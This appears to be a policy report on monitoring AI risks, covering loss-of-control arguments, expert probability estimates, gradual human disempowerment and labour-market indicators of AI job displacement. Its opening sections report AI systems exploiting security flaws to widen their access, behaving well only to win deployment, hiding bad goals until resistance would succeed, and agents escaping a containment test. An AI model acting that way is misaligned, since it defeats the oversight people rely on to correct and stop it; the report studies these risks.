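Stix and colleagues focus more on the conditions that precede a disaster. They use "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources, access and permissions to cause bounded or strict loss of control if something goes wrong. People may create this state by putting capable systems into power grids, armed forces or AI research and gradually loosening the limits on them. A system may also create it by exploiting security flaws to extend its own access.

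Loss of control then needs only a trigger. This could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to its goals. Their example is an early language model that, when asked about one very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not eliminate such faults. Until a trigger occurs, loss of control is "suspended", and people may not know whether their safeguards are preventing it or they have just been lucky.

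Stix and colleagues conclude that a society in this state will probably face a loss of control eventually, because every deployment adds another chance of one. This conclusion holds if the risk per year stays roughly constant or rises. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years. But if the chance starts at 1% and engineers halve it each year by learning from small failures, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the state lasts. Stix and colleagues have reasons to expect that the yearly risk might stay constant or rise, because each new model or wider permission changes it, but they don't establish that it will.

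Still, the concept is useful for monitoring because much of it concerns present conditions. A public body can ask which systems have access to critical infrastructure, what they have permission to do and who can revoke that permission, without having to determine any model's goals.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics mostly deny either that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities or that people would fail to notice and stop them.

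The strongest argument against these abilities concerns whether AI systems can combine them. Most demonstrations so far come from contrived settings, and Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence from 19 studies of models up to mid-2025 only "weakly plausible", meaning that it leans towards the risk but has serious flaws. This rating is not an estimate that the risk is small. The claim that the abilities will never arrive is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and nobody has shown where such growth must stop.

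The best-known case for relying on ordinary engineering is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also contributed to the international report. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. They mainly dispute the deployment step, arguing that a system has to perform well on less important work before a company lets it run anything important. A system that misread instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at that earlier work. They also deny that safety depends on getting a system's goals exactly right. Engineers can restrict permissions, audit behaviour, build in fail-safes and strengthen the defences of whatever an AI might attack, much as they already do with people and software they don't fully trust.

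The two camps do agree that safeguards could help people keep control of AI systems. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system the fewest permissions it needs, a standard rule of computer security. Uuk and colleagues accept that sufficient safeguards might let people keep control of a misaligned system, although researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be sufficient for a very capable one.

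Cotra's argument is one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A trial period weeds out incompetent systems, but a system that behaves well because good behaviour leads to deployment would pass. A sceptic can answer that monitoring continues after the trial, and that a system consistently deterred from misbehaving is, for practical purposes, under control. That holds only as long as the monitoring is effective, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken it, because a company that checks every action and withholds permissions gets less out of its agents than a rival that doesn't.

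Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the engineering comparison, noting that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have all behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time, despite extensive testing. But flying also became very safe because investigators studied the crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. The comparison supports the sceptics if AI failures are visible, survivable and similar to later ones, and the pessimists if early failures are hidden or people cannot recover from the first serious one. The July attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for each side, because agents escaped a test conducted by a company with strong reasons to contain them, but people then stopped them.

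I find the engineering case persuasive for the systems and failures people already understand.

 It is weaker for a system that can recognise a test, because the trial period is then no longer a fair trial.

### How far expert estimates differ

With no past cases to count, experts give very different probabilities. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. Another group was asked about the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording must have changed the answers considerably. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance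 of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Estimates of the overall risk vary partly because differences at each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of 41%. At 50% per step the result is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%. A monitor will learn more by asking experts about each step than by averaging their totals, because the answers show which step they disagree about and what evidence might change their minds.

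Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make this risk a national security priority. That is a reasonable view of the stakes, but it doesn't settle which measures are worth taking.

### What tests and deployment can show

Researchers can test a model's abilities by putting it in a sealed copy of a computer network and seeing whether it gets out, copies itself or misleads an overseer. They can also show that a training method sometimes produces unintended goals, as in the coin example. But a fully realistic test of whether a system could defeat every attempt to stop it might cause the harm it was meant to detect. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may never obtain realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, and that a lack of such evidence wouldn't show that systems lack the abilities.

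Only deployment shows what access and permissions firms grant, whether staff still check a system's output after a year without mistakes, and how long it takes to shut down a system that other services depend on. Drills can help estimate shutdown time, but the system usually isn't resisting during a drill.

Some steps in the argument may be impossible to observe. If a system acts on a bad goal only when resistance would succeed, it will look safe in tests and in use. To detect the goal, researchers would need to learn to identify goals reliably from a model's internal workings. Stix and colleagues warn that if people lose control gradually, it may be hard to say when they lost it. According to Uuk and colleagues, people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them. A monitor therefore can't rely on incident reports to warn of such cases.

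## How people could lose influence gradually, and how to measure it

Governments and companies take account of what people want partly because they need those people. A factory needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, and a ruler needs soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove these needs one after another until people have no effective way to steer the economy, the state or their own culture.

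Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit influence. Voting and consumer choice are explicit, because people state a preference and the institution has some reason to follow it. Implicit influence comes from the institution's dependence on people. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a motive to keep its population healthy, educated and employed, even if its ministers don't care about them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. It could also make institutions better at pursuing aims that never matched what people wanted, such as keeping customers hooked on an app.

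### The economy, the state and culture

People who lose their wages also lose the ability to threaten a strike and much of their influence as customers, since firms produce for whoever has money. Firms may also let AI systems make purchases and investments, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their competitors.

A state needs its citizens less as more of its revenue comes from machines. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, compares this to rentier states, which live mainly off a resource such as oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. The comparison still works without that claim, because the Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous services but little say in government. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes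 may therefore still look after them, but at its own discretion. Norway is a counterexample, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still needed its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state would not need them in those roles.

Until now, a culture that left people unable to work or feed themselves could not last. If machines do the work, that limit on culture disappears. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch.

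Each of these changes can speed up the others. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has reason to relax the rules that slow them down. Faster automation then leaves more people without wages, so they have less money to support unions, newspapers and campaigns. If popular culture comes to treat human judgement as a source of delay and error, fewer voters will object. People's influence could also reinforce itself, with prosperous voters electing governments that protect their position.

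### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, including that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything the systems earned for themselves. Humans would then keep economic power, but far fewer of them would hold it.

Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that property and taxation both depend on state enforcement, so people would rely more on the state just as it came to need them less. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author responded that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might.

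Another objection is that people will keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, expects people to retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority after losing influence. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name although the king has no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that formal authority can outlast influence, but it is weak evidence that this happens without a fight.

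AI systems that faithfully served their users might help people defend their interests. Davidson expects truthful assistants to warn leaders that they are about to lose control, and thinks the few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries could agree to prevent it. Kulveit argues that a ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry as an institution rather than the minister, who might end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson doubts this, because ministers could notice and change the system's goals. Another co-author replied that leaders might knowingly accept power now even though they would lose control later, and that competitors would then feel pressure to do the same.

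Much of this dispute is about whether even the last powerful people would lose their influence. Davidson guesses that, if developers solve alignment, such a loss is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it much more plausible that most people would lose influence while a small elite kept it. A public body would want to know about that outcome too, so its indicators should measure how influence is distributed among people as well as their total influence.

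Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that much of the work can wait until the problem is clearer. This argument depends on people still being able to reverse the process later. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites theories in which the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reverse it disappear beyond some threshold. But the process might stop well before that threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technical progress, which a financial crash or a public backlash could prevent.

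### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the portion of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It should fall if production comes to depend less on people. In the United States it was 52.8% of non-farm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026). For much of the post-war period it was between 60% and 66%. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6% (slightly less than one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to the data service FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

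US workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). This figure covers the whole economy, so a monitor shouldn't add it to the business series.

The official statistics appear quickly, but the first figures are provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) came out on 5 November, five weeks after the third quarter ended. The bureau initially put the first-quarter labor share at 54.1%, as Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported, but had lowered it to 53.7% by the time Daily Sabah published *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). That revision is nearly half as large as the fall over the past year. The labor share also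 lags behind events because it changes only after firms have changed how they produce.

Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it can fall even when labour costs rise. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), while FRED shows the share falling 1.8%, which implies that prices rose by slightly more than 3%. AI may have helped firms widen their margins, but weaker competition or an oil producer's gains from expensive energy would have the same effect, so a sustained fall in the share would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

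The longer decline in labour's share has other explanations too. The share was above 64% in 2001 and dropped after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, long before companies sold AI systems that could write or program. Daily Sabah cites weaker unions and factories moving abroad. Texas Border Business adds that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Computers wear out quickly, so heavy investment in data centres can lower labour's share without raising owners' net income by the same amount.

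Suppose labour's share fell steadily to 45% over the next five years. This would show that pay had grown more slowly than the value of output, but not that workers had become poorer or that AI was the cause. People in general might not have lost influence either, because pension funds and small shareholders receive part of the profits. The evidence for a loss of influence would be stronger if the share also fell after subtracting the cost of worn-out equipment, and if a shrinking group of owners received the gains. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital.

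A steady labour share can also be misleading, especially in a country that imports its AI. Suppose a British firm has sales of 100 and pays 60 in wages, then replaces half its staff with an AI service that costs 20. If the supplier is British and employs almost nobody, wages are now 30% of the two firms' combined output. If the supplier is American, the fee leaves the country and British output falls to 80, so wages are 37.5% of British output. Labour's share is higher in the second case even though Britain has lost more.

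### Tax revenue from work

One way to estimate how much a government depends on its workers is to calculate the share of total tax revenue that comes from taxes on pay, including social security contributions. In the European Union, that share has been roughly half for years, according to the European Commission. The figures are annual and usually appear a year or more late.

The share of revenue that comes from taxes on work can fall even when the state depends on people as much as before. If a government lowers payroll taxes and raises consumption taxes, workers pay the same money in shops instead, and the share falls. It also falls when a stock market boom brings in more capital gains tax. The total amount of revenue matters too, because if AI profits leave the country untaxed, taxes on work may keep their share of a shrinking total.

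*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this problem for a country such as Britain. One parameter sets the share of the AI's intellectual property that foreigners own. The government has to decide how to share out concentrated gains if the owners are at home, but it may not be able to tax the income at all if they are abroad. The main experiments hold the AI owners' income at about an eighth of output, which the paper describes as conservative.

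Taxing AI would protect the budget, but it wouldn't restore the state's need for its citizens. *Position* recommends that governments pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to help people who no longer work. By the paper's reasoning, a state that relied on the tax would resemble an oil state, so citizens would need some other guarantee of their influence.

### Concentration of computing power and the AI market

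*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, says that a few companies, mostly in high-income countries, have the capacity to develop and sell advanced AI. They found no index designed to track how power was shifting among the groups involved in AI, so this indicator has no agreed latest value.

The usual measure of concentration in a single market is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market score 3,000, while a monopoly scores 10,000. If the two largest firms merge, the score rises to 5,400. The result depends on how the analyst defines the market. Twenty competing chatbots would give a low score, even if all of them ran on two companies' models. It therefore makes sense to calculate separate scores for chips, data centres, models and finished products.

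Companies publish their accounts within months, and data centres take long enough to build that construction plans give some advance notice. Concentration can rise because one company has a better product, and fall because chips become cheaper or a developer releases a model for anyone to run. Neither change is much evidence about the influence of ordinary voters.

Kim and colleagues propose a composite index of power over AI that would measure more than resources. It would cover what gives an actor power, how the actor uses it, which matters it extends to and how strong it is. Experts from companies, universities and civil society would choose the details over several rounds of surveys and discussion. The proposal is so far a framework without scores, and power over AI is narrower than people's influence over their society.

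### Public decisions delegated to AI

The share of public decisions delegated to AI reflects people's loss of influence more directly than any income statistic, but hardly anyone can measure it. Moon and Boudreaux report that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose developing them with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions.

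Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people they contain.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how they change as AI systems take over seats.

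| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can pass something without AI support only if all three people agree. The size of the minimal coalitions never changes, so a monitor who recorded only their size would miss this loss of influence. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, which is another reason to record who belongs to each coalition.

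Few governments are likely to give an AI system a formal vote, but AI could still influence decisions through agenda control, which Moon and Boudreaux describe as shaping the options that reach human decision-makers. If a system narrows forty possible prison sites to three, ministers still make the final choice, so counting votes would not detect the system's influence.

An office could log whether AI drafted, recommended or made each decision, and publish the results within weeks. The share of decisions involving AI would depend on what counts as a decision. If appointment reminders count, a million automated ones could outweigh a few hundred rulings on child custody. Reporting high-stakes decisions separately avoids this problem.

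Logs also can't show whether a human reviewer is really deciding. If an official approves 99% of an AI system's recommendations on benefit claims, either the system is very good or the official has stopped checking. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples they ought to reject. If the official catches 45 out of 50 planted errors, the review works, but catching only five suggests rubber-stamping. A commenter on the post warns that such tests mostly cover expected errors, and that staff may spot a problem but stay silent because they fear liability.

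### Personal reliance on AI

Measuring lost influence means checking whether people can still form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgements and act on them. Usage figures, such as ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, don't measure this. Someone who gets AI to write all their code may have more control over their life than before.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and users appeared to follow them word for word.

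The low rate is reassuring about a typical conversation, but at this scale it could still involve many people. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. The cause is uncertain because the assistants, the people who gave feedback or the problems they brought may have changed. Researchers can analyse such records within months if a company gives them access. Lasting effects on skill and judgement take longer to appear, as with the doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided. Researchers also can't tell from a transcript what the user did afterwards.

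*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical index for one person:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved without the adviser − the expected value of where their actual conduct leads.

Both terms use the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 70 points alone and their conduct after a year of AI advice is worth 55, the index is 15. Good advice can make the index negative. Calculating it requires an estimate of how the person would have done without AI, perhaps from a comparison group. The paper leaves out changes in the person's goals, so it doesn't cover an adviser that gradually persuades someone to want something else.

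### Whether people could take decisions back

People who have little influence today may still be able to recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore scores people's present influence from 0 to 1 and separately estimates how likely they are to lose it permanently. The paper acknowledges that scoring influence involves value judgements about which forms matter and whose interests count.

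Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. Once a year, a benefits office could process a week's claims without AI and record the time taken, the errors and the number of staff who still know the rules. If the exercise gets harder every year, the office is losing its ability to take the work back, even if its everyday service is becoming faster and cheaper.

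## Building indicators of job displacement

Employers seldom record AI as the reason for a job cut, so monitors have to measure displacement indirectly. They score occupations by exposure to AI, find out how many employers have adopted it, and choose outcomes to track, such as vacancies, layoffs or wages. Then they check whether those outcomes are getting worse where exposure and adoption are high.

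### Scoring occupations for exposure

An exposure score starts with a list of the tasks in each occupation, usually from O*NET, an American database in which workers rate how important each task is to their job. Eloundou and colleagues, from OpenAI and elsewhere, used it in 2024 to score 19,265 tasks. A task got 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Human judges scored the tasks, and ChatGPT's assessment broke ties. An occupation's potential exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance.

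Observed exposure instead reflects what people do with AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by task and divides each task's share of conversations equally among the occupations that include it.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both calculations with online merchants and gambling cage operators, who exchange chips for cash in a casino. Both record and execute sales, and cage operators also log phone calls. In the example, 60% of Claude use is for recording sales, 30% for executing them and 10% for logging calls.

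| Measure | Online merchants | Cage operators |
|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | (5 × 1 + 4 × 1) ÷ 9 = 1 | (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 0.5 |
| Observed exposure | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55 |

The merchants are twice as exposed on the first measure and less exposed on the second. Real occupations show less extreme differences, but the correlation between the two measures is only 0.55. Mathematicians have the maximum potential score, but their tasks account for only 0.36% of Claude use. Computer programmers have a potential score of 95%, and their tasks account for 6.16% of use.

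The observed score is a share of total use, so it would stay the same if everyone used Claude twice as much. It also depends on Anthropic's customers, a disproportionate number of whom write software. Neither score covers robots. If a company began selling a machine that could clean hotel rooms, cleaners would still look safe, so physical automation needs its own statistics.

Some indices try to separate jobs that AI would help with from jobs it would take over. The International Monetary Fund's version, used in the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), takes into account how much responsibility a job carries and how serious its errors are. By this measure, 35% of British workers are in exposed jobs where AI is more likely to assist them, and 32% are in exposed jobs where it is more likely to replace them. The split relies on a guess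 about what society will allow machines to do unsupervised, and the assessment warns that researchers have done little to check exposure indices against later changes in jobs. As a precaution, researchers can test whether a result holds across different indices. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, ran their analysis of AI and jobs with five exposure measures from four papers.

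### The US exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) on 27 August. According to TechInformed, the bureau combined three outside estimates of theoretical exposure with two records of actual use, one from Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. Infobae's *La IA no afecta por igual a todos los trabajos* (2026) reports that 213 of the 831 occupations have low exposure, and 206 each have moderate, high and very high exposure. Lawyers, journalists and translators are in the very high group, while firefighters and cleaners are in the low group.

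Each exposure category is a quarter of a ranking of occupations, so about 206 occupations would have "very high" exposure however capable AI was. If AI became much more capable at every job, the ranking might not change. The categories are useful for deciding which workers to compare, but the number of occupations in the top category would not measure progress in AI.

The bureau stresses that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and its projections for 2025 to 2035 vary widely within the top group. It expects employment to rise by about 5% for lawyers and nearly 4% for web developers, but to fall by 5% for customer service representatives. Education also seems to affect the outlook. In the previous year's projections, employment in the most exposed occupations grew 7.2% over the decade for those that require a degree and shrank 3.6% for those that require a high school diploma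 or less, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research*.

These projections are not evidence that exposure is mostly harmless. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that they assume technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and that the bureau adjusts them for AI only where the evidence is convincing. The bureau projects a loss of 141,800 customer service jobs over ten years, but according to Boesler, in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, the United States lost 130,180 in the year to May 2025 alone. That may have been an unusually bad year, but if the next few resemble it, the projected loss will be far too low.

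### Measuring adoption

An occupation can have a high exposure score for years before its employers adopt the technology. Surveying firms is the obvious way to measure adoption, but most problems with these surveys come from what they count.

The UK assessment reports that around one in five British firms use AI or plan to. The rate is 36% among firms with at least 250 employees and 14% among those with five to nine. In firms that have adopted AI, fewer than a third of employees use it. The share of firms that use AI can therefore be very different from the share of workers who are employed by such firms or who use AI themselves, though any of the three could be reported as "AI adoption". For example, if an economy has 10 firms of 1,000 people and 90 firms of 10 people, and 4 of the large firms and 13 of the small ones use AI, then 17% of firms use AI but they employ 38% of all workers. If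 30% of their staff use it, about 11% of all workers do.

Private data can give a very different picture. Hyman and colleagues cite a figure for AI adoption by US businesses that rises from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. Ramp can see quickly and accurately which of its customers pay for AI, but those customers aren't a random sample of US businesses.

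Even a good official series can break when the survey question changes. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed the AI question in its fortnightly business survey. The old version asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and the new one covers any business function. A bakery whose owner drafts job adverts with a chatbot could now answer yes, even if its use of AI hadn't changed. If, to use invented numbers, 12% of firms said yes in the last round of the old question and 20% in the first round of the new one, anyone who joined the two series would see adoption rise by two-thirds in a fortnight and couldn't tell how much of the rise was real.

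When the wording of a survey question changes, the safest course is to start a new series and measure growth only within each series. A statistical office that plans ahead can do better by randomly assigning half the firms to the old wording and half to the new for a few rounds. If 12% say yes to one version and 20% to the other in the same week, the difference must come from the wording or chance, and researchers can use it to adjust the older figures.

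### Choosing and combining outcomes

Suppose a bank employs 1,000 junior analysts, of whom 150 leave each year for other jobs. Normally it hires 150 replacements, but one year it decides that AI can do the work of those who left and hires nobody. The number of analysts falls by 15%, but because the bank has dismissed no one, the fall doesn't show up in data on layoffs or unemployment benefit claims. It shows up first in vacancies, then in hiring, and then in the number of people on the payroll.

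Vacancy data can also give false alarms. The UK assessment describes a study in which job adverts fell further in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but returned to their original level after about 20 months. Employers may also advertise one job several times, or fill a job without advertising it.

Average wages can mislead in the opposite direction. If a firm has ten juniors on £25,000 and ten seniors on £50,000, the average is £37,500. If it dismisses five juniors, the average rises to about £41,700, although nobody got a raise. It is better to follow the pay of the same people over time, or the pay employers offer for the same job.

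A monitor can combine exposure scores with an outcome by comparing how that outcome changes in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. McKinsey, a consultancy, found that UK job adverts fell 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, and 21% in the least exposed ones. Adverts for highly exposed occupations therefore fell by about 22% relative to the least exposed (0.62/0.79 ≈ 0.78), and the rest of the decline was common to both groups. This comparison removes the effect of a general downturn, but not of anything else that hit exposed occupations harder, such as higher interest rates. The next section covers methods for separating these causes.

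The comparison should also include adoption. The case that AI is displacing workers is stronger if job adverts fall most in exposed occupations whose employers have adopted AI than if they fall just as much where nobody uses it. Exposure, adoption and layoffs should not be averaged into a single index, because it could rise whenever a better model came out, even if everyone kept their job.

A single occupation can also dominate a group's total. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that AI might reasonably be expected to affect. Boesler reports that their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total US employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, the fall was 1.6%. A monitor should publish the list of occupations in advance and show the result with and without the largest exceptions.

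### California's unemployment tracker

On 25 June 2026, the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced a public dashboard that tracks unemployment insurance claims by exposure to AI. The state's version is on the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* page. The department supplies the claims data, and the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, analyzes it.

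People who claim benefits choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives that occupation a potential and an observed exposure score and puts the claim in one of three groups. Exposure is high if the score is at least 0.49 on the potential measure or 0.107 on the observed one. These cut-offs mark the top quarter of scores. Users can also break the claims down by age, education, industry, region and other characteristics.

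The first report found no statewide surge. Occupations with high potential exposure accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019, and Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase. However, monthly claims among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50%.

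AI may have contributed to these increases, but the timing weakens that explanation. The peak came only eight months after ChatGPT's release, when technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of people claiming benefits started to rise several months before the release. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic explains the later years less well, but they call the pattern descriptive and don't attribute it to AI.

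They also tested the tracker on six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Before the layoffs, former staff of these companies filed about 100 claims a week. Claims then spiked, mostly among people from highly exposed occupations, and about 58% of those laid off filed a claim within ten weeks. This is good evidence that the tracker can detect layoffs among office workers, but weaker evidence that it can detect layoffs due to AI, because a software company that cuts staff for any reason will produce many claims from software developers.

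The tracker's list of occupations is coarse. One category, "computing and account-recording occupations", covers bookkeepers, bank tellers, stock clerks and sports referees. Potential scores within it range from 0.18 for stock clerks to 0.89 for statistical assistants, with an employment-weighted average of 0.53. Everyone in the category therefore counts as highly exposed, including the stock clerks, who make up a fifth of it.

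Seasonal swings complicate the monthly updates on the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* page. For September 2026, the lab reported that highly exposed claims had risen modestly after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted three-month averages it published had fallen by 4.4% on the potential measure and 9.1% on the observed one. In October, it switched to adjusted averages, which fell from 50,500 to 49,800 on the potential measure. Comparing that 49,800 with the 49,900 published a month earlier would show almost no change, because the earlier figure was unadjusted.

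The October average on the observed measure fell by 1,300, which the lab considered within the normal range, so a rise of the same size would presumably have seemed normal too. For a three-month average to rise by 1,300, the latest month must have 3,900 more claims than the month it replaces. If 58% of laid-off people claim, that is about 6,700 extra layoffs. AI could therefore displace several thousand California workers in a month without showing clearly in the statewide total, so the breakdowns by region and industry are probably more useful for detecting such losses.

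### Britain's six groups of indicators

The tracker covers only layoffs. Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit, a government team, proposed a wider set of indicators in the January 2026 assessment. The table gives the unit's examples, and the last column adds a relevant figure for each group from the same document.

| Group | Examples of indicators | A figure from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
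| AI capabilities | Length and complexity of tasks that agents complete alone | Task length doubles about every seven months |
| Spread of AI | Adoption by size and sector of firm, individual use | Around one in five firms use AI or plan to |
| Changes to jobs | Exposure scores, adverts in exposed occupations, tasks within roles | About 70% of workers are in exposed occupations |
| Distribution of effects | Differences between regions, groups and career stages | Computer programmers aged 16–24 fell 44% in 2024 |
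| The wider economy | Employment, productivity, wages, the tax base | Productivity is about 20% below the US level |
| New jobs | New occupations, skills that employers ask for | None |

These groups cover most of the links between automation and mass displacement. The main omission is cost, since the unit doesn't propose measuring whether AI does the work more cheaply than people. Without that measure, it is hard to judge whether adoption is slow because of caution that will fade or because the product isn't yet worth buying.

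The empty cell is also a problem, because whether displacement lasts depends on whether new work appears. The unit lists new jobs among the gaps in the evidence. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* makes a similar point about the United States. A new occupation has no code in the official classification at first, so its workers are scattered among older categories. This may make the jobs AI creates harder to count than the jobs it destroys.

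In January, the unit was still developing the specific metrics. It intended to publish updates, subject to agreement across government on how to monitor the indicators and what to release. Other departments could use that condition to delay figures they find inconvenient. A publication calendar would reduce this risk, and California already publishes one with release dates set through January 2027.

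### The US workforce hub

The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 directed the Department of Labor to work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to create a hub for evidence on AI and work. The hub is supposed to publish regular analyses and plan for a range of possible impacts. In the first half of 2026, an official said the department aimed to launch it in "the coming months" but could not give a date, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. The National Law Review's *California Puts AI’s Workforce Impact on the Radar* (2026) also mentions a federal tracking bill introduced in Congress in June.

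The hub's most distinctive feature would be data from companies. The official, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that many of these companies had never shared such data with the federal government or the public, and that he expected it to contain leading indicators. In August 2026, the department also made a data-sharing agreement with technology companies. Firms that sell AI know which industries are buying it and which tasks customers hand over to it completely, information that no household survey could collect.

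Companies that supply data on job displacement have an interest in what the data show, so the terms of any data-sharing agreement matter a great deal. A company that can choose which figures to share, or stop sharing them after a bad quarter, has considerable influence over the result. The department could reduce this risk by fixing the variables and the schedule in advance and letting outside researchers examine the underlying records.

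### Comparing the sources

The quickest sources tend to cover the fewest people, and the most complete ones arrive late.

| Source | Delay | Size and coverage | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California benefit claims | Two to four weeks after the month ends | Nearly all claims, but only people who are eligible and apply | State agency |
| US employment by occupation | About a year | Detailed occupations across the country | Statistical office |
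| UK business survey | The January assessment used July figures | Firms in many industries, with answers from the firms themselves | Statistical office |
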